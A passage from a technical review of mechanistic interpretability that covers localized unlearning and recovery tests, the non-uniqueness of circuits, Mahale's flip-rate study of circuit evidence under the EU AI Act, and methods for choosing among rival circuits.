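| What they compared with the oracle | The same objective at random vectors | Other methods with other objectives |
| Recovery test | No | Yes |
| Result | No detectable advantage | Least recovery for email addresses, a tie with SimNPO for numbers |

The difference in the retain set row may explain much of the difference in side effects. Lee and colleagues first trained the whole model on the retain set, so the oracle vectors and the random vectors both held some of what it learned. Updating either could damage that knowledge, and there was no obvious reason for the oracle to be safer. In LACUNA, the retain set had its own weights, which the oracle could not touch, so a perfect retain score was much easier to achieve. Ordinary training doesn't separate the weights this way, so in this respect the design of Lee and colleagues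 is closer to what an engineer would face.

The choice of baseline matters even more. OracleGrad updates different weights from SimNPO, updates far fewer of them, and uses another objective, and any of these differences could explain its results. SimNPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points across the four kinds of data, whereas OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. Limiting the updates to any 15% of the weights might have prevented most of that loss.

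Boglioni and colleagues did not run a control that applies gradient difference to a random 15% of the weights, with settings tuned as carefully as the oracle's. Without it, their results can't separate the effect of location from the effect of the objective. The random selection should exclude the retain set's weights, because otherwise about a sixth of it would fall on them and the oracle would have an unfair advantage. If the control matched the oracle in both forgetting and resistance to recovery, location would not explain the oracle's success. If it matched the oracle in forgetting but more of the knowledge came back, that would show that location matters for erasure even though it doesn't matter for the outputs.

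MemFlex comes closest to such a control, since its settings also penalise performance on the forget set and reward retention, and its updates missed the target. It left many email addresses recoverable, which favours the location explanation. But it also trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 200 and selected its modules by gradient, so the comparison is heavily confounded.

Lee and colleagues' design has the opposite gap. They matched the objective and the number of vectors, so theirs is the better test of location, but they measured only the trade-off. A recovery test on their pairs of models would be the most direct way to settle the question. In one model of each pair, the weights that learned the forget set are untouched, so if location matters for recovery anywhere, it should matter there.

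Until someone runs these tests, the two experiments are compatible. An engineer can stop a model from giving an answer by changing any of many different sets of weights. Changing the weights that store the answer may make the answer harder to recover, but the evidence for this comes from one kind of data and a comparison that changed several things at once.

### Knowledge the model learned normally

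Both oracle experiments inserted the knowledge artificially. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied facts that models had learned in ordinary training, such as which sport an athlete plays. They argued that the usual methods, such as causal tracing, find the wrong part of the mechanism because they favour components with a large effect on the output. These components may only convert the fact into an answer. Guo and colleagues instead chose the MLP layers that look the fact up. To find these layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the model's activations and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, roughly layers 2 to 8.

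In one experiment, researchers tried to make models forget that basketball players play basketball. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport, first when prompted with the wording used in training and then on multiple-choice questions that offered four sports.

| Weights updated | Original wording | Multiple choice | Other athletes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located by attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% | 100% |
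| Located by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| All MLP layers | 0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |

Unlearning at the weights located by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, worked perfectly on the original wording. But the model kept almost all of the knowledge when tested with multiple choice, so it had a second route to the facts. Unlearning at the fact-lookup layers did far better, reducing multiple-choice accuracy to 11%, although guessing would give 25%. Every correct answer in the forget set was basketball, so a model could score below chance by avoiding the word "basketball" while still knowing who plays it.

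The row for random components may not show that location is crucial. Updating those components made the model forget almost nothing even with the original wording, possibly only because the training settings didn't suit them. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended strongly on which weights they updated. They tuned it for causal tracing, for the fact-lookup layers and for the whole model, but reused the causal tracing settings for random components.

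Guo and colleagues edited models to change the sports of individual athletes, then tested relearning. Models edited at the traced components recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts, while those edited at the fact-lookup layers recovered about 20%. In an appendix, they report that the baselines, including random MLP layers and the whole model, were "competitive" on this test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that output-based localization is a poor guide to unlearning, but weak evidence that editing the fact-lookup layers prevents recovery better than editing an arbitrary choice of layers. There is good evidence that the fact-lookup layers beat an arbitrary choice on multiple-choice questions, where they did best in all the editing tasks.

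### Separation instead of location

If the damage depends on how much the forget set and the retain set share, the important property may be how separate they are, regardless of where they are in the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this with six 254-million-parameter language models trained on the same Wikipedia text. For a share of training that varied by model, biology articles could update only a small group of weights (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer). The share was zero in one model, 100% in another, and 20% to 80% in the other four. The larger it was, the more the models' internal representations of biology differed from those of other subjects.

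The researchers then unlearned biology with three standard methods that used no information about the special weights. They compared the models once the error on biology had risen by the same amount in each. With WGA and RMU, unlearning did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the models with the most separate representations as in the ordinary model. With the third method, which pushes all the weights away from their original values, the damage in the ordinary model was only about 1.3 times as large, and the margins of error overlapped.

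The unlearning methods used no information about where biology was stored, so better targeting by the experimenters cannot explain the improvement. But the training both separated biology from other knowledge and concentrated it in a few weights, and the experiment does not show which of the two helped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training may also have changed other properties of the models. Even so, the result fits the comparison above. The LACUNA oracle preserved the retain set almost perfectly in a model where the forget and retain sets had different weights, while the oracle of Lee and colleagues had no advantage in a model where the sets shared weights.

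Some methods look for this separation in an existing model, and select directions instead of places. A direction is a combination of activations, and many weights can contribute to it. *RepSelect* (2026) removes the directions common in general text from each weight update, so that the update mainly affects what is specific to the forget set. In a test on hazardous biology questions with Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the average probability of the right answer from 16.0% to 2.0%, and a relearning test raised it only to 3.8%. NPO lowered the probability to 13.7%, and it rose to 14.8% after relearning.

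These figures are less informative about recovery than they seem. Both methods had to leave the model's behaviour on general text almost unchanged, and under that limit NPO removed very little knowledge. Slightly more knowledge returned after *RepSelect* than after NPO (an increase of 1.8 points against 1.1). *RepSelect*'s advantage is that it removed much more knowledge under the same limit, and most of that knowledge did not return.

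### Locations that move during training

Localized unlearning usually scores the weights once and then updates the selected ones many times, but these updates can change the scores. Suppose that the support for an answer is a² + b², with a = 2 and b = 1.5. The gradients are 4 and 3, so a method that selects the weight with the largest gradient picks a. Once training has reduced a to 1, the gradients are 2 and 3, and the method would now pick b. If the engineer keeps the original selection and reduces a to zero, the support falls from 6.25 to 2.25, and the remainder comes from b, which the method did not select.

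Later training can also reorganize knowledge a model already has. Wybitul and colleagues trained one model in their suite normally for the first 40% of the run, then restricted its biology updates. It ended up in the more separate group, along with the model whose updates were restricted from the start. The researchers compared finished models and did not follow the knowledge through a single run. Their training method was also designed to concentrate biology in chosen weights, so ordinary fine-tuning may move knowledge much less.

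An engineer can check for this by rescoring the weights periodically during unlearning and after any later fine-tuning. If the selection changes, the original location is out of date. If it stays the same, the engineer still has to run the recovery test, because a score that missed a second route at the start will probably miss it again.

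## Auditing a system with circuit evidence

Engineers who edit a model or remove knowledge from it can run the model afterwards to see whether the change worked. An auditor who relies on a circuit does not change the model, so no later result will show that the circuit was the wrong one. The main safeguard is that a second competent analyst can repeat the work and reach a conclusion that may be more or less detailed but does not contradict the first.

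A research paper that presents a faithful circuit shows that such a circuit exists, and it remains correct if another team finds a different one. But if two auditors file different circuits for the same system, a regulator cannot tell which to rely on. Mahale measured how often this would happen, using the European Union's AI Act as the legal setting.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Many of the Act's duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Mahale relies on three provisions.

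| Provision | Who must act | What they must supply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | The provider, who develops the system | Design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | The provider | An assessment of the human oversight measures needed, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the outputs | The same dates |
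| Article 86(1) | The deployer, who uses the system | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the two documentation duties. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the wording of all three provisions unchanged but lets smaller companies use a simplified form. Most systems on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

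The start date of Article 86 is harder to determine. The article lies outside the postponed chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. According to a Council of the EU working document on the draft amendment, this classification does not apply until that part does. On this reading, nobody can use the right before 2 December 2027.

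None of these provisions requires circuit analysis. Point 2(b) covers the system's design, including what it is supposed to optimise and the assumptions behind it, and a provider can supply much of this from design documents. Mahale quotes only the end of point 2(e). The full wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex IV*, requires an assessment of measures that help deployers, not an account of the model's internal mechanism.

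Article 86 has even less to do with circuits. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people who believe that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights have a right to an explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision. A list of attention heads would hardly help a rejected loan applicant do that. Mahale's study therefore matters only if a provider chooses to support its documentation with circuits, or if regulators come to expect it.

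### From 15,840 settings to one statement

Mahale searched for circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using the edge attribution patching family and a related gradient method. The search had seven choices: the discovery objective, the kind of ablation, the corrupted prompts it used, the evaluation metric, the threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Five of the seven kinds of ablation could use any of four sets of corrupted prompts, and the other two used none, which makes 22 combinations. The full grid was

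7 objectives × 22 ablation settings × 4 metrics × 3 thresholds × 2 prompt variants × 5 seeds = 18,480

One objective crashed in the software library's own code when run on the library's standard task. Mahale excluded it instead of repairing it, which left 15,840 settings. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement that a provider might file. In the main version, the statement has two parts: which layers dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. This gives nine possible statements, such as "late layers, sparse". Other versions are coarser or finer, and those meant for people affected by a decision begin with the part of the input that mattered most. Mahale did not use a language model to write the statements, because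 its own variation would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits.

Two numbers summarise how much the statements vary. The flip rate is the probability that two different settings lead to different statements, and the modal share is the share of settings that lead to the most common one. If N settings produce a statement and n_c of them produce statement c, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n_c(n_c − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1))

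modal share = largest n_c / N

Suppose ten analysts study one model, and five report early layers, three report late layers and two report middle layers. The modal share is 50% because half of the analysts give the most common answer, but the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen analysts disagree, is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or 69%.

In Mahale's grid the flip rate was 73.2%, not far from the maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", had a share of 41.1%, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", had 28.5%. A regulator who received both would have two incompatible accounts of the same behaviour in the same model. Simpler statements reduced disagreement, but not enough. The coarsest version for affected people allowed only two statements, and 39.5% of pairs still disagreed.

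Mahale fixed the analysis plan and success criteria and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome before running the grid, so the result is unlikely to come from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. The boundaries between the size classes matter little, since nine other ways of drawing them gave flip rates between 70% and 77%. Removing size from the statement reduced the flip rate to 57.3%.

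### Standardising one choice at a time

A regulator might try to solve the problem by prescribing one of the analytic choices. Mahale estimated the effect of doing this by comparing only settings that shared the same option for that choice.

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
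| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Random seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The choice of metric matters most, but even when analysts all use the same metric, they contradict each other in more than half of cases. Repeating the search with new seeds is the easiest check for researchers, but it would reveal almost none of the disagreement.

The choices that most change the circuits differ from those that most change the resulting statements. The combination of ablation and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric accounted for only 0.7%. A standards body that studied only the circuits would probably standardise the ablation, which would do very little to reduce variation in the statements.

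### What the flip rate includes

The 73.2% flip rate is a poor estimate of how often careful analysts would disagree about equally good circuits. Much of it comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 to 10,000 connections. The rate fell to 27.5% when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and to 27.1% when size was also removed from the statement. Random circuits had higher rates in the same two comparisons, 42.3% and 38.2%, so the circuits do carry some information about the model.

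The lower figure is an average of two extremes. In Mahale's results by size, the 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all led to the same statement, while circuits with ten connections disagreed in 45% of pairs. Most same-size pairs come from these two groups. Without the circuits that have 5,000 connections or more, the same-size flip rate rises again to about 45%.

The counts also imply that the largest circuits all received the same statement, "early layers, distributed", and that they account for 87% of its appearances. Its conflict with "late layers, sparse" is therefore largely a difference between huge and tiny circuits. The label "early" may not mean much for the huge ones, which probably touch nearly all of the model's 156 components. If the program counts components, as Mahale's account of the random circuits suggests, the early, middle and late layers would be almost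 tied.

A third of the 7,561 statements come from circuits with ten connections. The smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, while guessing between the two names would be 50% accurate. A circuit that performs this poorly does not explain how the model chooses the right name, so it is not a competing explanation to one that does. An analyst who required good performance would discard it.

These circuits survived because the four metrics were unequally strict. Only 0.3% of settings failed on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the circuit is removed. On sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, 77.9% failed, and on the other two metrics 63% and 68% failed. As a result, 52% of the surviving settings used comprehensiveness, instead of the planned 25%. A few connections can matter to the full model without being able to do the task alone, so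 small fragments easily pass this metric. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before the main run and reports it, but the flip rate still describes an uneven mixture of settings.

The study shows that published options can produce contradictory statements, but it doesn't measure how often two good analysts would contradict each other. Measuring this would require a set of circuits that all perform well and have similar sizes. The study also covers only one small model and one task. As of August, Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

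### Unrelated errors and shared computations

The circuits in the grid had a kappa of 0.015, so they agreed little more than chance on which prompts they got right. Mahale offers this as a reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that structurally different circuits for copying words performed the same computation. Mahale argues that if the circuits in the grid were interchangeable in that way, they would succeed and fail on the same prompts.

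But two accurate circuits can perform the same computation and still have a kappa near zero if the parts each search left out cause them to fail on different prompts. The copying circuits agreed about as often as their accuracies alone would predict, so their kappa was probably low too. The evidence that they share a computation came mainly from transfer tests and from swapping activations between prompts, which Mahale did not try.

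Comparing a good circuit with a poor one also limits how high kappa can be. Take a circuit that is right on 95% of prompts and another that is right on 51%. They can agree on at most 56% of prompts, and would agree on 50.9% by chance, so

highest possible κ = (0.56 − 0.509) / (1 − 0.509) ≈ 0.10

Many of Mahale's pairs are this uneven, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because kappa also stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 among circuits of the same size.

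The search method probably also matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which searches step by step, whereas Mahale's methods score each connection separately and keep the highest-scoring ones, which can leave disconnected pieces. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried one of Mahale's methods, EAP-IG, at the same circuit sizes as ACDC. In the four larger models, it recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many connections as ACDC to recover half of the full model's accuracy. If two circuits are fragments of one mechanism, they could easily fail on different prompts.

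The two studies are compatible because the copying circuits came from one method with fixed settings and mostly worked well, while Mahale's came from many settings and often worked badly. Transfer tests on Mahale's most accurate circuits, matched for size, would show whether they also perform the same computation. If they do, a filing that names early or late layers is misleading in a different way, because it presents a result of how the search was run as a fact about the system.

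### A rule for filing circuit evidence

Mahale proposes a rule that would let a regulator accept or reject such evidence without deciding which analysis is correct. The provider would follow five steps:

1. List every analytic choice and every option that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish the program that turns a circuit into a statement. It must always give the same statement for the same circuit, which rules out a language model.
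3. Run all the combinations and calculate the modal share and the flip rate.
4. File the statement only if the modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance that the regulator has chosen.
5. Report both numbers, the share of settings that produced no circuit under each option, and separate results for groups that might distort the total, such as circuits of different sizes.

The loosest tolerance Mahale considered, 20%, requires at least 80% of settings to produce the most common statement. GPT-2 small reached 41.1%, and every other version of the statement also failed.

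The rule's main advantage is that it shows how much freedom a provider had in choosing an analysis. A filing that gives only one circuit and its faithfulness score doesn't show how many other analyses would have led to a different conclusion. But a tolerance of 20% still allows two analysts to disagree more than 20% of the time. If 80% of settings give one statement and 20% give another, two analysts who each pick a setting at random disagree with probability 1 − 0.8² − 0.2², or 32%. If the remaining settings all give different statements, the probability approaches 36%. Mahale's criterion for serious instability was a flip rate above 20%, so a filing could pass the rule and still count as seriously unstable.

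The result also depends on the list in the first step. In Mahale's data, a provider who accepted only circuits with at least 5,000 connections would have a modal share of 100% and could file "early layers, distributed" at any tolerance. The regulator would have to notice that this excludes most of the grid and that the statement is nearly uninformative. The regulator need not choose the correct analysis, as Mahale rightly says, but it still has to judge which analyses are defensible.

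A vague enough statement will always pass. For example, "The model uses attention heads" has a modal share of 100% but gives an auditor nothing to check. The rule would work better if, before the third step, it required each circuit to perform the task to a stated level and the statement to be false of some plausible systems. Even then, the modal share measures only how much the settings agree. The statement could still be false if every setting in the grid shares the same flaw, such as a type of prompt that misses a second route to the output.

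### Choosing the most flattering explanation

The analysts discussed so far were honest and differed only in the choices they made. But a provider that wants approval has a reason to try several analyses and submit the one that looks best.

Suppose a lender's model approves loans by the earlier rule y = min(1, a + b), where a depends on repayment history and b on the applicant's postcode. For an applicant with a = b = 1, the circuit containing only a and the circuit containing only b each reproduce the output perfectly. The provider files the first, and an auditor who reruns that analysis confirms it. The filing is accurate, but an applicant with a poor repayment history and the right postcode will also get the loan. The auditor would discover this only by removing a and seeing that the output stays the same.

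Mahale's grid shows how little searching this might take. Only 8.5% of the statements named the middle layers. A provider who wanted that answer and tried 20 of the successful settings at random would have about an 83% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰), and could cite a published precedent for every choice in that analysis. The statements named "late layers" 43.6% of the time, so three attempts would give about the same chance of finding that answer.

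Aïvodji and colleagues described this danger for simpler explanations in *Fairwashing* (2019). They considered a company with an unfair model that outsiders cannot inspect, and showed that the company could search through simple rule sets that imitate the model and publish one that looks considerably fairer than the model is. The method depends on predictive multiplicity, meaning that many simple rule sets can match the model about equally well. An auditor can object that such rules only imitate the model, but a circuit is part of the model itself, which makes a selective choice of circuit harder to challenge.

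Psychologists faced the same problem with statistical tests. Mahale cites Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who showed in 2011 that researchers who don't disclose their analytic choices can present almost anything as significant. Researchers responded by reporting the results of all reasonable analyses together, and Mahale borrowed the grid design from that practice. The scores themselves can also be manipulated. According to Mahale, Hsia and colleagues found that two of the grid's four metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can be inflated without changing the model's predictions or explanations.

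Disclosure by the provider offers little protection if nobody else can run the analysis. Circuit searches require access to the model's weights and activations, which outside auditors often lack. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) calls the difference between what laws presume and what independent verifiers can examine the "audit gap". The amended AI Act narrows this gap by letting the EU's AI Office order access to the systems it supervises and appoint independent experts, who could then choose their own settings. The Act does not specify what those experts should do when their circuit differs from the provider's.

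### Auditing standards for interpretability research

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real disagreement of this kind. Two peer-reviewed papers gave competing accounts of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their experiments were too different to compare directly. Lan and colleagues argue that a hospital or a financial regulator cannot wait for a later paper to settle such a dispute, and that the field needs common standards for checking these claims.

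They propose a public platform rather than a finished standard. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper, and guidelines would develop from these results. Software would also record which assumptions each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the software would mark the claims based on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. The precedents they cite are reporting rules for gene-expression experiments and a system for grading medical evidence.

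Their first guidelines are sensible but general. Researchers should run their method on random models, test explanations on new kinds of input, report failures as well as successes, and confirm correlations by intervening. For activation patching, they should use several sets of prompts and record how much the outcome varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which audited ten well-known papers, would also require researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For an audit, these would include any assumption that the explanation is unique.

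Most of the guidelines apply to one study at a time, so two studies with contradictory circuits could both pass. Lan and colleagues describe a common check called minimality, under which removing any component from a circuit must make it match the model less well. In the lending example, the circuit with both a and b fails this check because either part can be removed without changing the output. The circuit with only a and the circuit with only b both pass. An auditor who insisted on minimality would therefore accept an incomplete circuit and reject the only one that shows both routes to a loan.

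Lan and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They want the guidelines to serve as minimum requirements, not as proof that a study is correct. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they advise against trusting an auditing system before researchers have tested and refined it in practice.

Lan and colleagues argue that even when an explanation lets engineers control a model, someone still has to define successful control and check that the test cases resemble real use. The editing experiments give another reason to doubt that control proves an explanation, since engineers could often control a model equally well from places that no method had located.

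The proposed platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive tests may require too much computation on frontier models. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract their circuits, although their models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and they ran only three repetitions per condition. Attribution methods are much faster, so Mahale could run thousands of settings, but in the direct comparison they produced much less accurate circuits of the same size. An auditor of a large system would therefore have to choose between many quick searches that may return only fragments of a circuit and a few slow ones that may miss the disagreement between circuits.

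## Narrowing the set of explanations or acting without a unique one

When an auditor or engineer finds several circuits that pass the same tests, stricter tests may eliminate some. If several remain, they may be able to combine the circuits, or compare the algorithms the circuits carry out and ignore their parts. A developer who has not yet trained the model can choose where it will store a piece of knowledge. Some purposes may not require a unique explanation.

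### Stricter tests

The simplest way to distinguish two circuits is to run both on more inputs and see which stays closer to the full model. In the two-part example, y = min(1, a + b), this doesn't help if a and b are always equal, because the circuit with only a and the circuit with only b then give identical outputs. On an unusual input with a = 1 and b = 0, the circuit with only b outputs 0 instead of 1. The circuit with only a makes the same error on the reverse input, so only the circuit with both parts matches the model on both inputs.

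Unusual inputs can be less helpful than this for choosing between explanations of a trained network. In one set of experiments, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, and found several sets of neurons that gave the right answer on all four ordinary inputs. They then added noise to the inputs, or multiplied them so that (0, 1) became (0, 10), but the two leading candidates still did about equally well. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the candidates differed, but one did better with noise and another with multiplied inputs. Some candidates outperformed the full network under noise. Training had constrained the second network only near the four ordinary inputs, so its behaviour elsewhere was a poor standard for judging its parts.

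The researchers next changed activations inside the first network. When they set the neurons inside a candidate to values from the normal range, one of the two leading candidates predicted the full network's response slightly better. Tests with extreme values could not help anyone choose between candidates. Nearly every candidate passed when its own neurons were set to extreme values, probably because these neurons' outputs level off, and every candidate failed when the neurons outside it were set to extreme values.

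The most useful tests measured whether the neurons outside each candidate set could restore the right answer without it, and whether disturbing those neurons spoiled the answer. The set that had been slightly ahead before did best on both tests, but several different sets of connections among its neurons still had identical scores.

Testing the remainder rules out both one-part circuits in the two-part example, since b restores the output when a is missing, and a does the same for b. But more than one circuit can pass the test. Chen and colleagues found two nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2 small that each did the task alone, and removing either one broke the model's performance, so both would pass.

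A test can also let an adversary choose the interventions. One Goodfire method splits a network's weights into simple components that must preserve the network's behaviour even when an adversary chooses which of them to ablate. The result of such a test depends on which interventions the adversary is allowed to make. Switching b off does not break the circuit that contains only a, but setting b to −1 does, because min(1, 1 − 1) = 0. If b never takes that value in the real model, this failure is no reason to reject the circuit.

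Choosing the smallest circuit, the obvious tie-breaker, did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' Boolean networks. They also object that it would be strange to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They see more promise in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one. Under this theory, an explanation must account for all of the network's states and causally justify anything it excludes. The circuit with only *a* would fail, because nobody could justify leaving out *b*.

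### Proofs about circuits

All of these tests use a limited number of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses neural network verification, a technique for proving that a property holds for every input in a continuous range. It joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then tests whether a verifier can prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A second kind of proof covers every value that the parts outside the circuit could take for inputs in such a range, so the result does not depend on choosing zero or mean ablation.

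The table compares two versions of a greedy search, one that tests sampled inputs and one that uses proofs. The networks classify images, and the parts are neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and filters for the others. Robustness is how often the circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the range.

| Dataset | Parts, sampled search | Robustness, sampled search | Parts, proved search | Robustness, proved search | Average time, proved search |
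|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed on some input close to those used to find them. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. The main obstacle is scale. These are small vision networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

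A proof that one circuit is faithful does not rule out other faithful circuits. In the two-part example with a = b = 1, the circuit with only a outputs 1 for every non-negative value of b, and the circuit with only b outputs 1 for every non-negative value of a, so a verifier would certify both.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". Their example is a network whose six parts output x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0, where ⊕ means XOR. The network combines all six outputs with XOR, so everything cancels except x2.

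| Circuit | What happens when parts are removed |
|---|---|
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any one breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not |
| Parts 2 and 4 | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it |
| Part 1 | No smaller circuit works |

A search that tries removing one part at a time can stop at the first circuit, even though two of its three parts are unnecessary. Requiring that no combination of parts can be removed still leaves five circuits: part 1 alone, and the four that pair part 2 or 3 with part 4 or 5. The set narrows to one circuit only if we require the smallest possible one, and in the two-part example even that requirement leaves two.

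### Conditions that make circuits more nearly unique

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines why some small networks trained on Boolean tasks have fewer rival circuits than others. It reports that training methods that encourage sparse networks correlated only weakly with uniqueness, while wider hidden layers greatly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly many redundant circuits.

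That last result is a reason not to treat the number of circuits as the number of mechanisms. It also fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations. Both results suggest that rival explanations are common when a network has more capacity than its task needs. This is hard to extrapolate to language models, which have far more capacity but also perform far more tasks.

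Whole attention heads and MLP layers recur more consistently across runs than neurons do, but Li and Subramani found that circuits made of neurons differed more between tasks. An analyst who switches from neurons to these larger components to get more agreement between runs may therefore end up with a description that would fit almost any task.

### Keeping what the runs share

If no test selects one circuit, an analyst can run the search many times and keep the connections that recur. The strictest version keeps only those that appear in every run. In the two-part example, a greedy search returns a or b depending on which it tests first. If the runs include both orders, no part appears in all of them, even though every run returned a working circuit. A majority rule is no better here, because if six runs out of ten return a, the rule keeps a and drops b only because of the order in which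 those runs tested the parts.

The number of runs also affects the result. If a connection appears in each run independently with probability p, then

chance of being in all n runs = pⁿ

chance of being in at least one run = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A connection that appears in 90% of runs has a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 runs, and one that appears in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once. As the number of runs grows, keeping only the connections found in every run therefore excludes important ones, while keeping every connection found in any run includes accidental ones.

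Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections found in most runs as a practical way to identify stable structure. In their copying experiment, a majority core worked far better than the connections common to every condition, but it is still only one of many circuits that work.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, combined pruning settings instead of runs. The method starts from an attribution graph, which records the estimated effects of a model's learned features on one another for a single prompt. It prunes this graph at nine settings, each with one threshold for features and one for connections. The connections that survive all nine settings form the core. It pairs strict feature thresholds with lenient connection thresholds, and vice versa, because otherwise one setting's circuit could lie inside all the others, and the core would be that circuit.

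On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than the union. Parekh tested the core by copying its features' activations from one prompt into another and measuring how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. Copying the core moved the output 57% as far as copying all the features in the union, compared with 20% for the same number of random features.

With nine pairs of thresholds, the core in Gemma contained more of the estimated influence than random connections from the union did on 37 of 50 prompts, but with five pairs, it did so on only 20. All the versions came from the same attribution graph, so they would all lack any route missing from that graph.

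An analyst can get a guarantee of stability by varying the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly deleted a random share of the examples and ran a circuit search on the rest. They kept a part if it appeared in more than a share τ of the runs, excluded it if it was absent from more than τ, and made no decision about the others. With high confidence, the decisions they did make stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the original dataset, where

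r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log(p) ⌋

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers five changes when p = 0.9 and none when p = 0.5, so a useful guarantee requires each run to use a small fraction of the data. For GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with the same or better accuracy.

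This guarantee is about one search method, not about the model. A greedy search that always tests a before b returns b for every sample of prompts in which both parts are active. The procedure would then certify that b belongs in the circuit and a does not, even though it would certify the opposite if the search tested b first.

### Removing every candidate

The intersection of several circuits may be a reasonable summary of them, but it is a poor guide to removing a behaviour. In the two-part example, the intersection is empty, so there is nothing to delete, and deleting only the majority's choice leaves the output unchanged. An engineer has to delete the union, which contains both parts. If a also helps with a second task and b with a third, deleting both parts damages those two tasks.

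The union can be much larger than any single circuit. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Each contained about 3% of the model's connections, but their union contained 20%. Chen and colleagues did not test the side effects of deleting the whole union, which would probably be severe because the model also needs many of those connections for other text.

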